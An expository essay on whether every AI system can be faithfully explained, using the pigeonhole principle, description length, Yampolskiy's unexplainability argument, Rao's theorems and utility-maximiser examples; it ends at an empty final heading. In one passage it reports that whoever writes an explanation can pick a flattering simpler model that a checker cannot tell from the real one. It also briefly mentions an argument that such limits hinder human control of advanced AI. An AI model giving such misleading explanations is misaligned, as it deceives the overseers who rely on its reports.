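# The pigeonhole argument against explaining every possible AI system, and what it leaves open for restricted classes

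## The counting argument and the claim built on it

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to give people usable explanations of why AI systems produce their outputs. Demand for these explanations grew as neural networks replaced older designs such as expert systems, which applied rules that human specialists had written and anyone could read. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights adjusted during training, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. Organisations now use neural networks in decisions about jobs, university places and loans, where the law often requires someone to give reasons.

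Most researchers look for better ways to explain AI systems, but a few have looked for limits that no method could pass. One proposed limit rests on little more than counting. There are vastly more possible AI systems than short texts, so no method can give each system its own. If two systems that behave differently share a text, it must be wrong about at least one of them. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued partly on this basis that some decisions of superintelligent systems will never be explainable, even in principle.

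The counting is correct, but its implications for the systems people actually build depend on which systems one counts and what the reader of an explanation already knows.

### Pigeonholes and files

If 16 pigeons go into 15 holes, at least one hole will hold two or more. This is the pigeonhole principle, and it is why no lossless compressor can shrink every file.

Lossless compression rewrites a file as a shorter one from which a program can rebuild the original exactly. Suppose a lossless compressor could shorten every file of N bits. There are 2^N such files, since each bit can be 0 or 1. There are 2^(N−1) files with N−1 bits, 2^(N−2) with N−2 bits, and so on down to the one file with no bits, which makes 2^N − 1 shorter files in total. That is one fewer than the number of originals, so at least two originals must compress to the same file. The decompressor receives only the compressed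 file, so it returns the same output for both and cannot rebuild both correctly.

The proof holds however the compressor works, so neither a cleverer method nor compressing the output again gets around it. In 1992 WEB Technologies nonetheless announced a program that it said could shrink any file above 64 kilobytes to about a sixteenth of its size, and could do so repeatedly. When a magazine tested a trial version, the restored files did not match the originals.

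The shortfall of one file grows quickly once the compressor has to save more than one bit. According to the online textbook *Data Compression Explained*, fewer than 0.4% of strings can be shortened by even one byte (eight bits), and every further byte divides that share by about 256. Also according to the textbook, a compressor that shortens some inputs must lengthen others, though it never has to add more than one symbol. The compressor can put one bit in front of each output to mark whether a compressed version or a plain copy follows.

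### An explanation as a compressed system

To carry this over to AI one has to say what an explanation is, in terms loose enough that few serious methods escape them.

A class of systems is the set of AI systems that some method has to cover. An explanation scheme for that class consists of a rule that gives each system s a text e(s), and an interpreter I that turns texts back into predictions. The interpreter could be a computer program or a person with a certain education, but it must be fixed before it receives any texts. Given a text e(s) and an input x, it returns a prediction I(e(s), x). The explanation is faithful if this prediction equals the system's real output s(x) for every input x. Whatever the interpreter has before it receives the text, such as the definition of the class, the language of the text or the rules of chess, is shared background.

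Faithfulness in this sense concerns only behaviour. Two networks with different weights that give the same output on every input count as one system here, so one text is enough to explain both.

Suppose the texts are limited to k bits. There are then 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1 available texts, including the empty one. Two systems that behave differently cannot share a text, because the interpreter would make the same predictions for both. So if the class contains more than 2^(k+1) − 1 systems, every scheme leaves at least one of them without a faithful explanation of k bits or fewer. If the class contains no more than that, we can construct a scheme by listing the systems and the texts in any order and pairing them off. The counting bound of a class of M systems is the smallest k that suffices, which is log₂ M, rounded down.

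The smallest interesting case has two yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have four combinations, and a function can assign yes or no to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions. Listing a function's four outputs takes four bits. No notation can give every one of the 16 functions its own description shorter than four bits, because only 15 strings are that short.

But suppose the reader knows in advance that the function is monotone, which means that turning an input from no to yes never turns the answer from yes to no. Only six of the sixteen functions qualify, and there are seven strings of two bits or fewer:

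| Function | no, no | no, yes | yes, no | yes, yes | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | no | no | no | no | (empty) |
| Yes if both inputs are yes | no | no | no | yes | 0 |
| Copies the first input | no | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| Copies the second input | no | yes | no | yes | 00 |
| Yes if at least one input is yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 01 |
| Always yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 10 |

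The worst case has fallen from four bits to two, with one text (11) left unused. It fell because the reader had already ruled out ten of the sixteen possibilities, not because of clever notation. A text now only has to distinguish among the remaining six.

The counting bound applies to a class of objects. For a single object, the corresponding measure is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the object. This can be much smaller than the object's appearance suggests, as the digits of π show. *Data Compression Explained* considers a compressor that treats every digit as equally likely and independent of the others. Such a compressor needs at least about 3.3 bits per digit, yet a program of a few lines can print as many digits of π as anyone wants. An object is incompressible if no program noticeably shorter than a full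 listing of the object can reproduce it. By the same counting argument, nearly all long strings are incompressible.

### Yampolskiy's argument

Yampolskiy defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions of an intelligent system in a way that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". He defines a related notion, incomprehensibility, as the inability of any human to completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. He uses the compression argument, among others, to support unexplainability.

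Yampolskiy starts from the difficulty of explaining a large network's decision, which depends on billions of contributing numbers. An explanation that leaves most of them out is inaccurate, as he illustrates with a mortgage application, while one that includes them all is "just a copy of trained DNN model" (a DNN is a deep neural network). A useful explanation therefore has to be simpler than the complete model while keeping all the information relevant to the decision. Yampolskiy reduces this task to lossless compression. Any decision derives from some input data and a model, and an integer can encode the two together. By the counting argument, some integers cannot be compressed without loss, so some decisions have no accurate explanation that is simpler than the model itself. An AI could keep to decisions that it knows to be explainable, but he rejects this as suboptimal.

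The argument implicitly assumes a limit on how long a text a person can comprehend. It needs this premise because the counting is about length, while the definition is about comprehensibility. The premise is easy to accept. If the limit is a thick book of a million characters, or eight million bits, then any class of 2^8,000,001 or more systems that all behave differently contains at least one that no such book describes faithfully, whatever language people agree to use. A limit ten times higher would change the number but not the argument.

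Yampolskiy limits this claim to "certain decisions", and says that he concentrates on a superintelligent AI acting in novel and unrestricted domains. He grants that narrow systems in restricted domains, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe, are both explainable and comprehensible, and that a spectrum of systems lies in between. In his closing section he writes, less carefully, that "a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable". This is hard to reconcile with an example a few pages earlier, in which a chess program explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves.

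In his 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, Yampolskiy made the claim part of a larger argument that several limits, including unexplainability, stand in the way of keeping advanced AI under human control.

Yampolskiy's own survey of the subject is more guarded. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty such results, notes whether each has been proved, and marks unexplainability as unproved. Its entry on unexplainability does not mention compression. It relies on another argument from his 2019 paper, which treats an explanation as a proof, maps an AI's decisions onto mathematical conjectures, and then applies Gödel's theorem that some true statements have no proof. Yampolskiy conceded in 2019 that this mapping need not preserve what a decision was about. If it doesn't, an unprovable conjecture does not imply an unexplainable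 decision. The survey adds that the definition does not specify what to measure accuracy against.

So the compression argument has to stand by itself, and its weak point is the last step.

### Which integers?

The counting argument shows that some integers do not compress. Applying this result to an AI requires the further premise that the AI's decisions are among those integers, which counting alone does not establish.

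Ordinary files can be compressed far more than the counting argument allows for most files. Yampolskiy cites the Hutter Prize when he introduces the reduction to compression. It is a contest in the lossless compression of a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia, and the record is about 116 megabytes, less than an eighth of the original, according to the Human Knowledge Compression Contest's *Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*. By the counting argument, almost no file of that length can be compressed anywhere near that much. The extract can be because people wrote it in one language, mostly about the same world, so it is far from random. Training likewise selects networks that do well on data, which usually have structure, rather than drawing networks at random. Whether that makes a network's behaviour short to describe depends on the training and the data. The answer might favour Yampolskiy,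 but he would need an argument other than counting to show it.

Counting establishes that every scheme with short texts fails on some system if the class is large enough, but not that there is a single system on which every scheme fails. That would be false, since for any one system there is a scheme whose interpreter already contains it and whose text is empty. If the interpreter is fixed, say as an educated adult of today, then some systems cannot be explained to that reader in a short text. This is the best version of Yampolskiy's claim, but it is still about the class of all systems. A smaller class may contain none of the systems that cause trouble, just as none of the six monotone functions needs more than two bits.

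Restricting the class is a familiar way around results of this kind. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe it for the "no free lunch" theorems about machine learning. Every learning algorithm performs equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems, but some do better than others once the problems are required to have more structure. Explanation schemes are in a similar position. With the one-bit marker used in file compression, a scheme can give short descriptions to the systems that have them and plain copies to the rest, making those copies only one bit longer. The impossibility of describing every system briefly is therefore no reason to expect trouble with the systems that have structure.

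Proving that a particular AI's behaviour is incompressible would close the gap, but an older theorem limits such proofs. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any formal system can prove facts about description length only up to some limit, a result that Brcic and Yampolskiy include in their list. Beyond that limit, one can know that nearly all strings are incompressible without being able to prove it for any particular string. The theorem is also a reason to be cautious about concluding that a system has no short description because a long search failed to find one. One can still show by counting that a class contains a great many systems with different behaviours, and conclude that most of them need long descriptions, without identifying which.

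Another problem is that Yampolskiy's definition is about decisions, while the integer he compresses encodes a whole model along with its data. A whole-system explanation accounts for what a system does on every input, and the counting bound above applies to it directly. A single-decision explanation accounts for why the system gave one output on one input. Yampolskiy requires only the information relevant to that decision, yet lossless compression of the model must preserve every weight, including those that made no difference to it. The minimum length of a single-decision explanation depends on how much of the input and the model affected that one output, which can't be inferred from the number of possible models.

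Explaining a single decision raises a separate problem. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that many models simpler than the real one will agree with any given output, so whoever writes the explanation can choose the most flattering model, and the person checking it cannot tell that it isn't the real one. They call their proof of this a sketch. They therefore hold that the only perfectly correct explanation of a decision is the full record of the computation that produced it, or something equivalent. This standard is stricter than faithfulness as defined above, because a much shorter program with the same outputs as a network on all inputs would be a faithful explanation of the network without showing how the network computes them.

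### What the interpreter already knows

No text is needed to identify the only member of a class, so an explanation may be short because the system is simple or because the interpreter already contains most of the information about it. People who run compression contests have learned to watch for the second possibility.

In early 2001 Mike Goldman was offering $5,000 to anyone who could compress a file of random data, with the contestant free to choose its length. *Coding challenge goes wrong* (Toohey, 2025) describes Patrick Craig's attempt. Craig paid the $100 entry fee and got Goldman to agree that he could send several compressed files instead of one. He asked for a file of 3,145,728 bytes, split it into 219 pieces, and left out a character where the pieces joined. The pieces came to 3,145,528 bytes. His decompressor, which rejoined them and restored the missing character at the joins,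 took another 156, so the total was 44 bytes smaller than the original. Goldman refused to pay, arguing that Craig had only shifted data into another part of the filesystem, and Craig eventually withdrew his claim.

Goldman was right that the file boundaries carried information, because a computer has to record where each file ends. The pieces averaged about 14,400 bytes, and recording a length of that size takes 14 bits, while the character Craig dropped at each join took only eight. The table of monotone functions above also relies on where texts end, since the texts 0 and 00 differ only in length. A reader who received them in one unbroken stream could not tell them apart. If all the texts had to be the same length, the six functions would need three bits each instead of at most two.

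Contests guard against this by counting the interpreter's size. In the benchmark that Mahoney maintains, which uses a billion bytes of English Wikipedia, a program's score is the size of its compressed file plus the size of the program that decompresses it. CoRecursive's podcast episode *The Hutter Prize* mentions a large language model that beat every compression record but still would have won nothing, because the model already contained most of the information about English that it needed, and its own size counts towards the total.

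It is less clear what should count toward the length of an explanation. Physics papers leave out most of what a physics degree teaches, and it would be unreasonable to count that material toward the length of each paper. Shared background can be left out of the count when the readers really have it and when it serves many explanations, not just the one at hand. In the mathematics of description length, moving from one programming language to another changes an object's description length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two, which is negligible for very long objects. For a text that a person has to read, the translator can be decisive, because it may amount to years of study or a body of knowledge that no person has. Yampolskiy touches on this when he considers one AI explaining itself to another, and objects that an accurate explanation would be specific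 to the encoding of the agent that receives it. Such a scheme is valid under the definition used here, but no human could take the place of its interpreter.

The same applies to the definition of the class. In the example, "the function is monotone" added nothing to the length of the explanation because the reader already knew it. Otherwise, someone would have to tell the reader and establish that it was true. We can rely on a promise of short explanations for a class of AI systems only as far as we have evidence that the system in question belongs to that class.

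Staying within the counting bound does not make a class understandable. The scheme that proved the bound achievable was a numbered list, which can be useless to people. Imagine an archive of a million trained networks that all behave differently. Nineteen bits are enough to pick out any of them. "Network 482,113" is then a faithful explanation in the full technical sense, provided that the interpreter has the archive and can run the networks in it, but a person who reads it learns nothing about what the network does or why. Longer texts can fail in the same way. Yampolskiy observes that one could in principle convert any neural network into a large decision tree made only of "if" statements, and that the result would be "human-readable not human-understandable".

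## All yes-or-no functions and all smooth functions

The counting argument is strongest for a class with no restrictions, such as all systems that take ten yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, so a table of 1,024 answers records everything such a system does. There are therefore 2^1024 different systems, a number with 309 digits.

Copying out the table takes 1,024 bits, which equals the counting bound for the worst case. Almost all the other functions are nearly as hard to explain. There are 2^1014 − 1 texts of 1,013 bits or fewer, which is less than 1/1,024 of the number of functions. So under any explanation scheme, fewer than one function in 1,000 has a faithful explanation at least 11 bits shorter than its table. Explanations have to be slightly longer if each text must also mark its own end. In that case, by a count in *Shannon Information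 and Kolmogorov Complexity*, nearly every long table needs a description at least as long as the table.

Even a function with few inputs can require a description longer than a person could read. A function of 23 yes-or-no inputs has a table of 8,388,608 answers, and nearly all such functions require a description longer than eight million bits, the length of a thick book.

### Allowing some wrong answers

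People rarely need an explanation that predicts every answer correctly. If a few wrong answers are acceptable, one text can explain several functions, so the scheme needs fewer texts.

For example, if an explanation of a yes-or-no function of two yes-or-no inputs may get one of the four answers wrong, four functions are enough to explain all 16: "always no", "yes only if both inputs are yes", "yes unless both inputs are yes" and "always yes". Each of the 16 differs from at least one of these in at most one answer. Three explanations are too few, because each covers only the function it describes exactly and the four that differ from it in one answer, so three cover at most 15 functions. Allowing one error therefore reduces the worst-case length of an explanation from four bits to two.

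The same reasoning works for a table of N = 2^n answers when a fraction d of them may be wrong, with d no more than one half. A text serves every function whose table differs from the text's predictions in at most dN places. The number of these functions is at most 2^(N × H(d)), where H is the binary entropy function:

H(d) = d × log₂(1/d) + (1 − d) × log₂(1/(1 − d))

H(d) is 0 when d is 0 and rises to 1 when d is one half. N × H(d) is roughly the number of bits needed to list which answers are wrong. According to Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, the estimate is too high by at most a factor of order √N, which amounts to a few bits for a table of this size.

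There are fewer than 2^(k+1) texts of k bits or fewer, so together they serve fewer than 2^(k + 1 + N × H(d)) functions. To serve all 2^N functions, k has to be about N − N × H(d) or more, which is (1 − H(d)) × 2^n bits. Taking 11 bits off this length again leaves a scheme that serves fewer than one function in 1,000, so the formula describes typical functions and not just a few bad ones. For ten inputs it gives:

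| Share of answers that may be wrong | Number of wrong answers | Length for a typical function | Share of the full table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,024 bits | 100% |
| 1% | 10 | about 941 bits | 92% |
| 10% | 102 | about 544 bits | 53% |
| 25% | 256 | about 193 bits | 19% |

At 50% the formula gives zero, as expected, because either "always yes" or "always no" is right at least half the time. Vereshchagin and Vitányi also prove that no table needs more than the formula gives plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the table's length.

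Allowing errors therefore shortens the explanation a great deal, but for a typical function the shorter text is hardly a summary. At 1% error it saves 83 bits, which is about what it would take to list the ten or so wrong answers. The table has no pattern for the text to capture, so the text can only get shorter by getting more answers wrong.

Functions with some structure can behave very differently from typical ones. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that some long tables have an exact description about 73% as long as the table, while a description about 8% as long as the table gets five-sixths of the answers right. A typical table needs a description about 35% as long as the table for that accuracy. For the unusual tables, allowing a third of the answers to be wrong instead of a sixth barely shortens the description.

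They also report an experiment with a black-and-white picture, which is a yes-or-no function because each position is either black or white. They added random noise to a simple picture of a cross. Because no program can compute description length exactly, they used an ordinary compression method instead. Reproducing the noisy picture took about 3,100 bits. The best approximation at about 250 bits removed the noise and differed from the original clean cross in only three pixels. The picture had an obvious pattern, so the experiment doesn't indicate how often AI systems have one, but it shows that the loss from shortening a description depends heavily on the function.

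### Explanation as approximation by something simpler

In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) builds a general theory on this trade-off between length and error. Rao treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a function g that approximates f and people can interpret. Rao counts g as interpretable if its description length, K(g), is at most a threshold of k bits, then examines how small the error can be for a given k and how large k must be for a given error. The error can be an average over inputs or the largest error on any input.

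Two of the theorems concern perfect explanations. Under Rao's "complexity gap theorem" (Theorem 2.17), g must differ from f on at least one input if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a certain constant. If g and f agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also be a program for f, and K(f) could not exceed K(g). This proof doesn't need the constant, only the fact that no program for f can be shorter than the shortest one.

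By Theorem 2.22, a simple function f, whose description length K(f) is at most C bits, has an explanation of at most C bits with no error, because f can serve as its own explanation. So a system has a faithful explanation within a given length exactly when its description is no longer than that.

This is correct, but it doesn't help much with a real model unless one knows the model's description length, which the size of its file doesn't reliably indicate. For example, a network with a billion weights might answer "no" to every input. Its file takes up gigabytes, but a one-line program that always prints "no" computes the same function. By Theorem 2.22, this network has a tiny faithful explanation, whatever its weights are.

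Rao estimates description length for several kinds of model from the number of weights, rules or stored examples they contain. These estimates are upper limits, because writing out the model is one way to describe its behaviour and there may be much shorter ways. They can show that a short explanation exists but can't rule one out. Rao later also treats the same estimates as lower limits when arguing that a simpler model must approximate a larger one with an error that depends on both their sizes (Theorem 3.18). The network that always answers "no" is a counterexample. Rao's theorem on regulation, which also starts from models too complex for people to understand, has the same problem when applied to a particular model.

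The gap theorem also doesn't establish how large the error must be. It is consistent with an explanation that is wrong on one input in a trillion or on half of them. Measuring the largest error doesn't help when outputs are yes-or-no, because a single wrong answer already makes that error as large as possible.

### How wrong a short explanation of a random function must be

Rao does give a size for random functions. Theorem 2.21 concerns a yes-or-no function of n inputs, chosen uniformly at random. The current version of the paper claims that, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), every explanation of up to 2^n − n bits, less a constant, is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. That range of explanation lengths is far too wide. The arithmetic below is a new check, and is not taken from a published correction.

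Rao's proof begins with a fixed explanation g. A random function agrees with g on each input with probability one half, so on average they agree on half the inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that they agree on more than three quarters is at most e^(−2^n/8), which is about 2^(−0.18 × 2^n). There are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of k bits or fewer, so the chance that any of them agrees with the random function on more than three quarters of the inputs is below 2^(k + 1 − 0.18 × 2^n).

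The proof is sound up to this point, and its upper bound on the probability is small as long as k stays somewhat below 0.18 × 2^n. Rao then sets k close to 2^n and concludes that the bound is still small. But the exponent is then about +0.82 × 2^n, so the bound is far above 1 and holds for any probability. With ten inputs, the proof covers explanations of up to about 173 bits, whereas the limit in the printed theorem is about 1,014 bits minus the constant.

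No proof could establish the theorem over its printed range, because the entropy formula puts the length needed for 25% error at about 0.19 × 2^n bits. A cruder scheme also contradicts the theorem. With ten inputs, it lists the function's answers for the first 614 of the 1,024 input combinations, then adds one bit giving the more common answer among the remaining 410. The text has 615 bits and is wrong on at most 205 combinations, or 20%, whatever the function. With n inputs, the same scheme needs about 0.6 × 2^n bits. The program that reads the text adds a fixed length, but as n grows, the saving of about 0.4 × 2^n bits eventually exceeds it.

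Even under the corrected theorem, an explanation that predicts three quarters of a random function's answers has to be nearly a fifth as long as the full table, and the table doubles in length with every added input. Rao suggests that complex AI systems may behave somewhat like random functions in certain regions of their inputs, though whether trained networks do is a separate question.

### Why smoothness is not enough

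Many AI systems output a number, such as a probability or a risk score, and one might expect that number to change little when the inputs change little. A function is Lipschitz with slope limit L if its outputs at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. Here, "smooth" means Lipschitz, although mathematicians often use the word for something stricter. Rao notes that neural networks are Lipschitz if their weights are bounded and their neurons use suitable functions.

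Requiring functions to be smooth looks like a strong restriction, since it rules out sudden jumps. Describing a smooth function exactly can still require infinitely many digits, so it makes sense to ask how long an explanation must be to keep every output within some error δ of the true one.

Rao's Theorem 3.2 uses a grid. For a function of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, it divides each input's range into m equal parts, giving m^d cells, and records the function's value at the centre of each cell. No point in a cell is farther than √d/(2m) from its centre, so using the centre's value for the whole cell gives an error of at most L × √d/(2m). This bound is within δ when m is at least L × √d/(2δ).

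With a slope limit of 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, a function of two inputs needs each input's range divided into 8 parts, which makes 64 cells. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, six bits per cell record the values precisely enough, so the explanation takes 384 bits, or 48 bytes. With ten inputs, each range needs 16 parts, which makes 16^10 cells, about 1.1 trillion. At nine bits per cell, the explanation takes more than a terabyte.

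The grid shows that a certain length is enough, but not that it is necessary, because another method might produce a shorter explanation. Rao offers Theorem 3.4 as the lower bound. As printed, the theorem is that for any function f with slope limit L, every explanation of k bits or fewer has a largest error of at least some constant times L × 2^(−k/d).

This also has a simple counterexample. A function that always outputs 0.5 satisfies every slope limit, and a very short program describes it with no error. So a bound of this kind can hold for some smooth functions but not all.

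The proof has two gaps. First, Rao reasons that because there are at most about 2^(k+1) explanations of k bits, each one can divide the space into at most that many regions with constant output. But the number of possible programs does not limit how many different outputs one program can give. A short program that returns its first input unchanged gives infinitely many. Second, the slope limit only caps how much f can vary within a region, but Rao uses it as if f had to vary that much.

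Even if the bound held, it would be too weak to support Rao's conclusion that the exponential growth with the number of inputs is unavoidable. Ignoring constants, it requires only about 33 bits for ten inputs and an error of 0.1, while the grid has a trillion cells.

The conclusion is still right for the class as a whole. Ten inputs between 0 and 1 form a ten-dimensional cube with 1,024 corners, one for each combination of ten yes-or-no answers. At each corner, a function can either have or lack a peak of height 0.5 that slopes down to zero at a distance of 0.5. The corners are at least 1 apart, so the peaks never overlap, and the slope is never more than 1. These choices produce 2^1024 smooth functions, and any two of them differ by 0.5 at some corner. An explanation within 0.1 of one function can't also be within 0.1 of another, so each text can explain at most one. Some of these functions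 therefore need an explanation of at least 1,024 bits, and fewer than one in 1,000 can be explained in 1,013 bits or fewer.

The smooth functions of ten inputs include a copy of every yes-or-no function of ten inputs. The slope limit rules out sudden jumps but allows any pattern of answers at the corners.

Smaller errors leave room for more peaks and so more functions. The mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Tikhomirov worked out the general rate of growth in terms of metric entropy, which is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of functions needed to have one within δ of every member of the class. Metric entropy extends the counting bound to explanations with errors. For smooth functions of d inputs with slope limit L, it grows like (L/δ)^d. Vozmishchev (2026), in *Description Complexity Bounds for Analytic Approximations of Lipschitz Functions*, proves a version of the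 result directly in bits, using peaks for the lower bound. For functions of one input, Vozmishchev divides the input range into about L/(4δ) cells, each with or without a peak slightly more than 2δ high. With ten inputs, a slope limit of 1 and an error of 0.01, the same construction gives 24^10 cells. Some smooth functions therefore need more than 60 trillion bits to describe to within that error, in any language that people or programs might use.

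Vozmishchev also shows that lengths of this order are enough. In one dimension, the method joins points with slightly rounded straight lines and records only how the slope changes from one stretch to the next. Each change takes one of nine values, so four bits per point are enough. The upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate but differ widely in size. For one input and small errors, the lower bound has a factor of 1/16 where the upper bound has 435, and the factors grow exponentially with the number of inputs. So the terabyte that Rao's grid needs at an error of 0.1 is enough, but the true minimum could be much lower. The peaks at the corners show only that some functions need at least 1,024 bits.

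A neural network cannot escape these bounds by encoding the function more cleverly in its weights. Lanthaler (2024), in *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators*, shows this by counting bits. If the weights take up B bits, a network of a given design can represent at most 2^B functions, so B must be at least the metric entropy of the class the network is meant to cover. Counting weights instead can be misleading, because some networks of fixed size can approximate every continuous function as closely as one likes, but only if their weights can have unlimited digits, which real computers cannot store. Lanthaler applies the bit count to systems whose inputs are themselves functions, such as the starting state of a fluid. For these systems, the number of bits needed grows exponentially as the error shrinks, even with a slope limit.

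### When only a few inputs matter

Now suppose only two of the ten inputs affect the output, and the reader knows there are two but not which ones. There are 45 ways to choose two inputs from ten, so naming them takes six bits. The rest of the explanation is the grid for two inputs, which has 64 cells. The total is 390 bits instead of more than a terabyte, for the same slope limit and error.

Restricting yes-or-no functions shortens their explanations in the same way. If at most three of the ten inputs matter, there are 120 ways to choose them and 2^8 = 256 possible tables for the eight combinations of those three. Specifying the inputs takes seven bits and specifying the table takes eight, so the explanation takes 15 bits instead of 1,024 and makes no errors. A person could also read and use it, unlike a terabyte of cells.

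The difference comes from how many separate facts it takes to specify a member of the class. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) contrasts smooth functions with a much smaller class, in which a single number between 0 and 1 determines each function. Making the explanation ten times as accurate adds only about 3.3 bits in the small class, but it multiplies the necessary length by about ten billion for smooth functions of ten inputs.

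Real data may allow a similar reduction, because the inputs that occur in practice usually fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. In Theorem 3.17, Rao replaces the number of inputs with the dimension of the region where the data lie. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 inputs stay close to a ten-dimensional surface, so the exponent falls from 1,000 to 10. But ten dimensions can still mean a trillion cells, as the grid showed. The reader also has to know where the surface is. If that is not part of the shared background, the explanation has to describe it, and a complicated surface could take a long description. The theorem also gives no guarantee for inputs away from the data, where an unusual case might fall.

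Evidence that most inputs don't matter can also be hard to get. Someone who can only query a yes-or-no system with ten inputs would have to try all 1,024 combinations to be certain that seven of the inputs never matter, because any combination they left out could be the one exception.

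## Systems that maximise a specified utility function

If only three of a system's ten inputs matter, a short explanation is possible because few functions ignore the other seven. Knowing what a system maximises can shorten its explanation even when every input matters. A route planner that always finds the fastest journey might change its answer if any one of a million roads closed, so a table of its answers would be too long to write out. But "it gives the fastest route" describes every answer to a reader who has the same map.

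### A policy in four parts

A specified utility function is a written rule, known in advance, that gives every outcome a score. Each system in this class has such a function, a list of available actions, a world model that predicts the outcome of each action, and a tie-breaking rule. In every situation, the system takes the action whose predicted outcome scores highest, using the tie-breaking rule if several actions share the highest score. If the world model gives only probabilities for outcomes, the system compares the actions' average scores, weighted by probability. The system's policy is the complete rule that assigns an action to every situation.

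A system that maximises a specified utility function can be written in a few lines of code. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell sketched one during a debate about AI safety, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) quoted and criticised the sketch in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. The program goes through the possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, calculates its utility, and stores the action if it scores higher than the best so far. If several actions tie for the highest utility, the program keeps the first one it considered.

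Adding up the parts gives an upper limit on the length of a faithful explanation:

length ≤ utility function + world model + list of actions + tie-breaking rule + a small overhead

The overhead covers the loop that compares the actions, plus the markers that show where each part ends. The number of inputs does not appear in the sum. A system with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs faces 2^1000 situations, too many to store a table of its actions. But if its four parts take 50,000 bits, it has an explanation of about that length, or two to three pages of text.

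This class can still be enormous. Up to 2^50,001 − 1 systems, a number with more than 15,000 digits, could have descriptions of 50,000 bits or fewer. In machine learning, a utility function that scores each step is usually called a reward function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) notes that a reward function is usually much more succinct than the policy, especially for tasks that involve planning.

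### One rule for 33 million positions

The game of Nim shows how large the saving can be. Players take turns removing one or more counters from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Five heaps of 0 to 31 counters each give 32^5 = 33,554,432 positions, if the order of the heaps counts. A position has about 77 legal moves on average, so a table with one move for each position would take about 200 million bits.

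A perfect player doesn't need the table. The player writes the size of each heap in binary and adds the numbers without carrying, so that a column of the sum is 1 if an odd number of heaps have a 1 there, and 0 otherwise. The rule is to leave heaps whose sum is zero. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the addition looks like this:

| | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap of 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heap of 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
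| Heap of 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum without carrying | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Only the twos column is odd. Taking two counters from the heap of three changes the heaps to 1, 4 and 5, which makes every column even. No other move wins, because making the twos column even by changing either of the other heaps would mean adding counters.

The rule works because a player who faces a sum of zero cannot leave a sum of zero. Any move changes at least one binary digit of exactly one heap, so the column containing that digit becomes odd. A player who faces any other sum can always make it zero by finding the leftmost odd column, picking a heap with a 1 in that column, and flipping that heap's digit in every odd column. The leftmost flipped digit goes from 1 to 0, so the new number is smaller and the player can reach it by removing counters. Taking the last counter leaves a sum of zero, so once a player starts leaving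 zero sums, the opponent can never take the last counter.

Perfect play still leaves some choices open. In one position out of 32 the sum is already zero, and a perfect player may make any move because they all lose against a perfect opponent. There are 1,048,575 of these positions, not counting the finished game. If a player's moves in them followed no pattern, describing those moves would take more than six million bits. A tie-breaking rule makes that description unnecessary. For example, the player could make the winning move in the first heap that allows one, and otherwise take one counter from the first heap that isn't empty.

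The general recipe also gives a short description of this player. The utility function assigns 1 to a win and 0 to a loss, and the world model consists of the rules plus the assumption that the opponent plays perfectly. A program could use this description to find the best moves by working backwards from the end of the game through all the positions. The binary rule gives equally good moves, but a person can apply it on paper. The two descriptions are similar in length, but the general recipe's takes far more work to apply. For many other games, people know only that kind of description.

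### Which utility functions count as specified

The length of the explanation depends on how many utility functions the system might have. If the reader already knows the utility function and the other three parts, the class has one member and the explanation can be empty. If the system might have any of 1,000 known utility functions, ten bits are enough to identify it. If it might have any utility function that fits on a page of 3,000 characters, the explanation has to include that page. All of these lengths are manageable, but if "specified" means only that the system maximises some utility function, restricting the class no longer shortens the explanation.

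For any policy, however erratic, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to the action the policy takes in each situation and 0 to every other action. A system that maximises this function does exactly what the policy does. There are no ties, because only one action in each situation scores 1. Looking further ahead would not change the system's choice, because the policy already gets the highest possible score at every step. Armstrong and Mindermann use this construction in one of their proofs.

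So every policy maximises some utility function, which means the class of systems that maximise some utility function includes every system. The full counting bound therefore applies again, which is 1,024 bits for yes-or-no functions of ten inputs. Writing out the utility function amounts to copying the table of answers.

Requiring a utility function to score outcomes instead of actions rules out this construction only if the description of an outcome omits the actions that led to it. If the only outcomes are winning and losing, as in Nim, a utility function can only rank winning higher, rank losing higher, or score them equally. If it scores them equally, all actions tie, so any policy is a maximiser and the tie-breaking rule contains all the information about the policy.

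If the world model is unrestricted, the class also expands to include every possible system. Suppose the reader knows that the system maximises its predicted chance of winning. For any policy, there is a world model that predicts a win after the action the policy takes and a loss after any other action. The model may be absurd, but a system that uses it maximises the known utility function and follows the policy exactly. Knowing the utility function therefore doesn't limit the system's behaviour unless the reader also knows something about the world model and the tie-breaking rule. Since the phrase "maximises a utility function" can fit a system with any policy, the explanation is short only if these parts are short.

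### The world model and the exceptions

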